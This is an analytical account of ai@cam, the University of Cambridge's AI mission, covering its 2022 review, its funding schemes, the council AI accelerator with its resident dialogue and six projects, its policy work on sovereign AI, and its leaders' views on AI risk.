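The Accelerate Programme helps individual researchers to use AI. In late 2021 Montgomery and Lawrence took on the larger problem of how the University of Cambridge as a whole should organise its work on AI. Their answer was ai@cam, which Montgomery now directs.

### The 2022 review

The review drew on a survey and workshops with Cambridge's AI researchers in the winter of 2021 and spring of 2022. Three outside readers commented on drafts. The result, the University of Cambridge's *AI@Cam* (2022), came out on 29 April. Anne Ferguson-Smith, then the pro-vice-chancellor for research, credited Lawrence and Montgomery with leading it.

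All six of Cambridge's schools were doing AI research, but the university lacked ways of joining that research up and putting it to use. The review set out nine "tensions", several of which stem from what universities reward. Suppose a computer scientist and a hospital doctor combine two existing methods into a tool that shortens waiting times. The hospital benefits, but reviewers at a computer science journal may see nothing new in the method, a medical journal may struggle to find anyone who can judge the code, and neither researcher gets much credit towards promotion. If the tool works, it needs engineers to make it reliable, and industry tends to hire them away. A company or council that could use the tool may have to know somebody at Cambridge to find out it exists.

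The review also warned that people's expectations of AI often exceeded what it could do, and pointed to poor methods and bias as causes. It cited a study of AI for breast cancer screening in which 94% of the systems were less accurate than two or more radiologists reaching a joint verdict, and another that examined hundreds of AI tools for Covid-19 and found none fit for clinical use. Those results are several years old, and the systems have improved a great deal since.

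It proposed a "flagship mission" to bring disciplines together and involve affected people and outside partners in designing research. The mission would also give new projects somewhere to start quickly, widen AI teaching, and connect Cambridge's experts to national policy. It would build on departments' existing work without taking it over. One model was Cambridge Zero, the university's climate initiative.

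Two of the review's other examples anticipate what ai@cam did later. At the Cancer Research UK Cambridge Centre, a patient group helps frame the questions for ovarian cancer research. Birmingham City Council, trying to cut carbon emissions from housing, often had to rely on data from reports commissioned for other purposes. The review asked whether Cambridge had any way to find out what a council in that position needed.

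### How ai@cam works

The mission dates from 2023, according to ai@cam's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025). The date of Montgomery's appointment is less clear. The article she and Lawrence published alongside the review, ai@cam's *AI needs to serve people, science, and society* (2022), gave only her post at Accelerate. By the time of ai@cam's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) she was signing as Director and Lawrence as Chair. (Some sources call her an executive director, but that is her title at Accelerate.)

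A steering group from across the university guides the work. Besides Lawrence, it includes the current pro-vice-chancellor for research, John Aston, the economist Diane Coyle, and professors of engineering, astronomy and mathematics. Everyone on the 2026 list works at Cambridge. The absence of a resident or a council officer is noticeable because the mission aims to involve affected communities in shaping AI.

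ai@cam describes its method as a cycle, or "innovation flywheel". It looks for problems by talking to the public and to organisations that provide services, pays teams from several disciplines to work on them, helps the teams to put their results into use, and passes the lessons to policymakers.

ai@cam assembled teams through its first AI-deas competition, whose 2023 call drew 73 proposals from 27 departments. At a workshop that November, researchers reworked the proposals into larger programmes. Five programmes, on mental health, fertility, language, public services, and climate and nature, won about £150,000 each. Two more challenges followed, on education and cultural heritage. In 2025 ai@cam turned to six-month sprints for new projects because AI was changing too quickly for two-year programmes.

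### The Local Government AI Accelerator

The fullest trial of the cycle is a scheme that pairs Cambridge researchers with councils. In ai@cam's *New funding call launches to support AI innovation with local government partners* (2025), Montgomery explained that the scheme was needed because councils want to explore AI, but the pressure of running daily services makes it hard to try anything out. She was also the named contact for applicants.

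It began with a public dialogue, the method of Montgomery's 2017 project at the Royal Society. ai@cam hired the research agency Hopkins Van Mil, which recruited 95 Cambridgeshire residents. For five days in November 2025, they watched introductory videos online, some featuring Montgomery and Lawrence, and discussed invented cases, such as software that takes notes for social workers or identifies people at risk of homelessness. On 14 November, 29 of them met in Cambridge to agree principles.

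ai@cam's *Public dialogue on AI in local government* found that residents were cautiously optimistic. They wanted councils to start with the problems that mattered most to people, even where the savings were smaller, and to test a system thoroughly before expanding it. They wanted a named person to be responsible for each use of AI, a human available to anyone who wanted to speak to one, and staff who kept the skills to do the job if the system failed. They also wanted to know where the savings went. Their firmest limit was that AI should not make final decisions that directly affect people's lives.

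Later that month, 21 teams from local councils presented their own AI projects and problems. Much of what they wanted matched what residents had said, but ai@cam's *What Local Government Needs from AI* (2025) identifies some conflicts. Several councils hoped chatbots would handle routine enquiries. Residents pointed out that people who ring the council have usually already tried the website without success, so a call that looks routine to the council may need a person to answer it.

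The selection criteria reflected the residents' views in fairly general terms. ai@cam's *Local Government AI Accelerator* lists public benefit, technical feasibility, the strength of the council partnership, the potential to work for other councils, and what a project would teach even if the AI failed. Under public benefit, reviewers considered whether a proposal fitted the public's expectations, "particularly regarding human oversight, transparency, and accessibility". Applicants had to explain why AI was the right tool and how they would address the concerns raised in the dialogue. The criteria do not mention jobs or reinvesting savings, both of which residents had stressed.

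ai@cam credits the dialogues of both November 2025 and May 2026 with informing these criteria, but only the first can have done so. The call for proposals opened on 8 December and closed on 13 February. ai@cam's *Cambridge launches AI Accelerator to help local government deploy AI* (2026) announced the six winners on 29 April, and residents met the project leaders on 15 May. (The original plan was to meet in March, the date that ai@cam (2026) gives in an online summary. That would also have been too late.) Residents therefore influenced the rules of the competition and commented on the winners, but they did not help to choose them.

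The May group had 26 people, all from the original 95. ai@cam's headline figure of more than 120 participants seems to count them twice.

Each project receives up to £25,000, from £180,000 provided by the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government. ai@cam's *AI in Local Government* (2026), the final report on the dialogue, records what residents made of them:

| Project | What it would do | A doubt residents raised |
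|---|---|---|
| MAPLE | Digitise the maps in planning applications | Loss of entry-level jobs and skills |
| SHIFT | Run and analyse the yearly survey of housebuilders | Unusual answers could disappear into broad categories |
| PRISM | Predict which council homes will need repairs | Councils already fail to fix faults they know about |
| Fly-tipping | Spot dumped waste with cameras on bin lorries | The real problem may be waste disposal policy |
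| Choice-based lettings | Show how bids for social housing succeed or fail | It adds no homes and may raise false hopes |
| Human-Oriented AI | Set rules for systems that identify vulnerable tenants | Tenants may resent the label |

Residents were happiest with MAPLE. When someone applies to build an extension, they may send in a hand-drawn or photographed map. A specialist officer then lines it up with the official map and traces the boundaries, which takes between five minutes and more than an hour. MAPLE would find the map in the document, match it to the official one and extract the features, with a measure of confidence in the result. The officer would check the result and remain responsible for it. The team hopes to cut the time per map by at least 75%. Many residents had assumed that all AI resembled ChatGPT and were reassured to learn that MAPLE was a small system built for one task,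 with modest energy needs.

PRISM met more criticism. It would combine records of a building's age, repairs and energy performance with data on extreme weather and anonymised information about tenants to map the homes most at risk. One participant saw no use in this for a council that ignored complaints: "We're capable of raising problems ourselves, and we do, but then nothing happens." This is a strong objection, because better predictions will help only if the council has the money and staff to act on them, and a £25,000 software project cannot provide either.

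It is too early to say whether these conversations changed the tools. The teams will deliver their first results over the coming year, and ai@cam plans a public showcase. It is also unclear how well the tools will work elsewhere, since South Cambridgeshire District Council is involved in five of the six projects and the sixth is with the London borough of Camden.

### Results so far

In 2025–26 ai@cam supported 29 projects: seven AI-deas challenges, eight sprints, the six council projects, and eight that apply AI to the university's administration. These figures are ai@cam's own, and they are more convincing for some projects than for others.

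ai@cam's most striking claim is that tools for detecting dementia early, developed by a team led by the psychologist Zoe Kourtzi, are three times more sensitive than current practice. The tools could also reduce the number of patients needed for an Alzheimer's trial by 90%, presumably because researchers could select people whose disease is likely to progress. A spin-out company, Prodromic, is working to bring the diagnostics into the NHS. Kourtzi, whom ai@cam funded, says that the team's brain health hub would not exist without ai@cam.

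Other projects are further along in practical use. A sprint on crop disease now supplies wheat disease forecasts to farm advisers in nine countries, and an Ethiopian government institute has begun a new collaboration as a result. ai@cam reports 87% accuracy for a tool that predicts the outcome of IVF, but this figure means little unless we know how often a simple guess would be right.

The university's exam administrators spend weeks each year checking that students' choices of papers comply with the regulations, and they hoped that AI could do it. They turned out to need mainly an ordinary Python script, with AI helping to refine the code. The check can now run in seconds. Residents in the council dialogue had asked for this kind of scrutiny, and ai@cam deserves credit for publishing the result.

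AI-deas projects have won over £300,000 in further funding. The much larger figure of £150 million refers to bids that ai@cam supported, including over £100 million in proposals to philanthropists, so it reflects funding sought more than funding received.

ai@cam's 2026 report also acknowledges that schemes such as the Accelerator depend on funding from year to year, and calls the gap between its model and the money for the next phase its "central challenge". It wants endowed professorships, money for postdoctoral researchers and steady core support. In making this case it says that the Accelerator has already proved its value. That is premature, since it had chosen the projects less than three months earlier and none had yet delivered its results.

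### The Policy Lab and sovereign AI

ai@cam launched its Policy Lab around the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. By mid-2025 the lab had published five briefs with other Cambridge centres, on subjects including generative AI and intellectual property.

Its main subject since then has been sovereign AI, meaning national control over AI capacity. In July 2025 it brought together more than 50 people from over 30 organisations to help the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) think through its strategy. The brief that followed in October, written with the Bennett School of Public Policy and the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, found that Britain had a strong base in its research and AI investments, but was weakened by gaps between innovation policy, industrial strategy, competition policy and procurement. For instance, a government might pay for a national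 supercomputer while its departments sign long contracts that tie public services to a foreign supplier. The country would still depend on that supplier, even though each decision could make sense to the officials who made it.

Cambridgeshire residents raised a similar worry. In ai@cam's *Building AI for public services like public infrastructure* (2026), one of them fears that an American company will eventually win control of council data by being better and cheaper. ai@cam responds by treating AI in public services as infrastructure, with local institutions developing small, open-source systems and keeping the data under British governance. This looks achievable for planning maps, but it is less clearly a solution for work that needs the most capable general-purpose models, which councils cannot build themselves.

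The lab briefed DSIT's AI team on the findings in January 2026, and the government held a Sovereign AI Forum for industry leaders in Cambridge the following month. These meetings show that officials wanted to hear from the lab, but are weak evidence that it changed government policy. ai@cam lists "policy frameworks adopted by government" among the year's results, but the national policy work it describes consists of briefings, workshops and ministerial visits.

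### The case for universities

Montgomery and Lawrence set out the thinking behind much of this in *Universities play a vital role in the future of AI* in April 2025. They argued that the public has grown sceptical of AI and is right to be. Almost a decade of dialogues had shown that people wanted help with health, communities and democratic government, but AI had delivered much less in practice than its laboratory performance promised.

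They blamed this partly on developers who do not understand the settings where their systems will be used, and compared it with the earlier failures of Lorenzo, a troubled NHS records system, and Horizon, the accounting software whose errors led the Post Office to prosecute innocent branch managers. In both cases, they argued, the designers did not know enough about local needs, users had no effective way to report problems, and managers imposed the system rigidly.

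Lawrence and Montgomery's alternative is to build tools with the people who do the work. Planners near Cambridge were developing a tool with universities that could cut the staff time needed to analyse responses to public consultations from over a year to two months. Lawrence and Montgomery hoped staff would spend some of the saved time teaching colleagues, so that good tools would spread from one professional to another. They call this an "attention reinvestment cycle". Universities would bring the parties together as "neutral conveners".

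The argument is persuasive about design, but Horizon is an awkward example for it. Branch managers reported that the figures were wrong, and the Post Office refused to believe them. Closer work with users might have caught the faults sooner, but it could not have made the Post Office listen. PRISM's critics made a similar point about their councils. The reinvestment cycle also needs managers who won't take the saved time for other purposes, which is difficult for a council short of money.

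Universities are not entirely neutral either. Residents in the May dialogue valued Cambridge's independence from government and business, but the ministry pays for the Accelerator, and ai@cam is seeking partnerships with major technology companies. These ties need not distort its advice, but they give people a reason to ask who is paying for each project.

### Montgomery on the risks of AI

In the work she has signed for ai@cam, Montgomery treats risk mainly as a matter of how people deploy AI. In their 2022 article, she and Lawrence warned that careless use could deepen social and economic inequality. They called for engineers who can deploy systems safely and monitor them, and for regulation that keeps up. The review they led took the same approach, and its examples of failure included out-of-date data and systems that introduce or reinforce bias.

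Their joint introduction to ai@cam's first annual report came after the AI Safety Summit, where governments discussed the dangers of the most advanced models. They wrote that technological change had brought "serious questions about the risks of AI" into public debate, and concluded that research and policy needed closer links. They did not say which risks they considered most serious. In their July 2026 foreword to the ai@cam dialogue report, they returned to accountability, human judgement and whether AI is the right tool for a task.

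None of these texts discusses whether advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. They were written for particular purposes, mostly to do with universities and public services, so they are not evidence of what Montgomery thinks about these risks.
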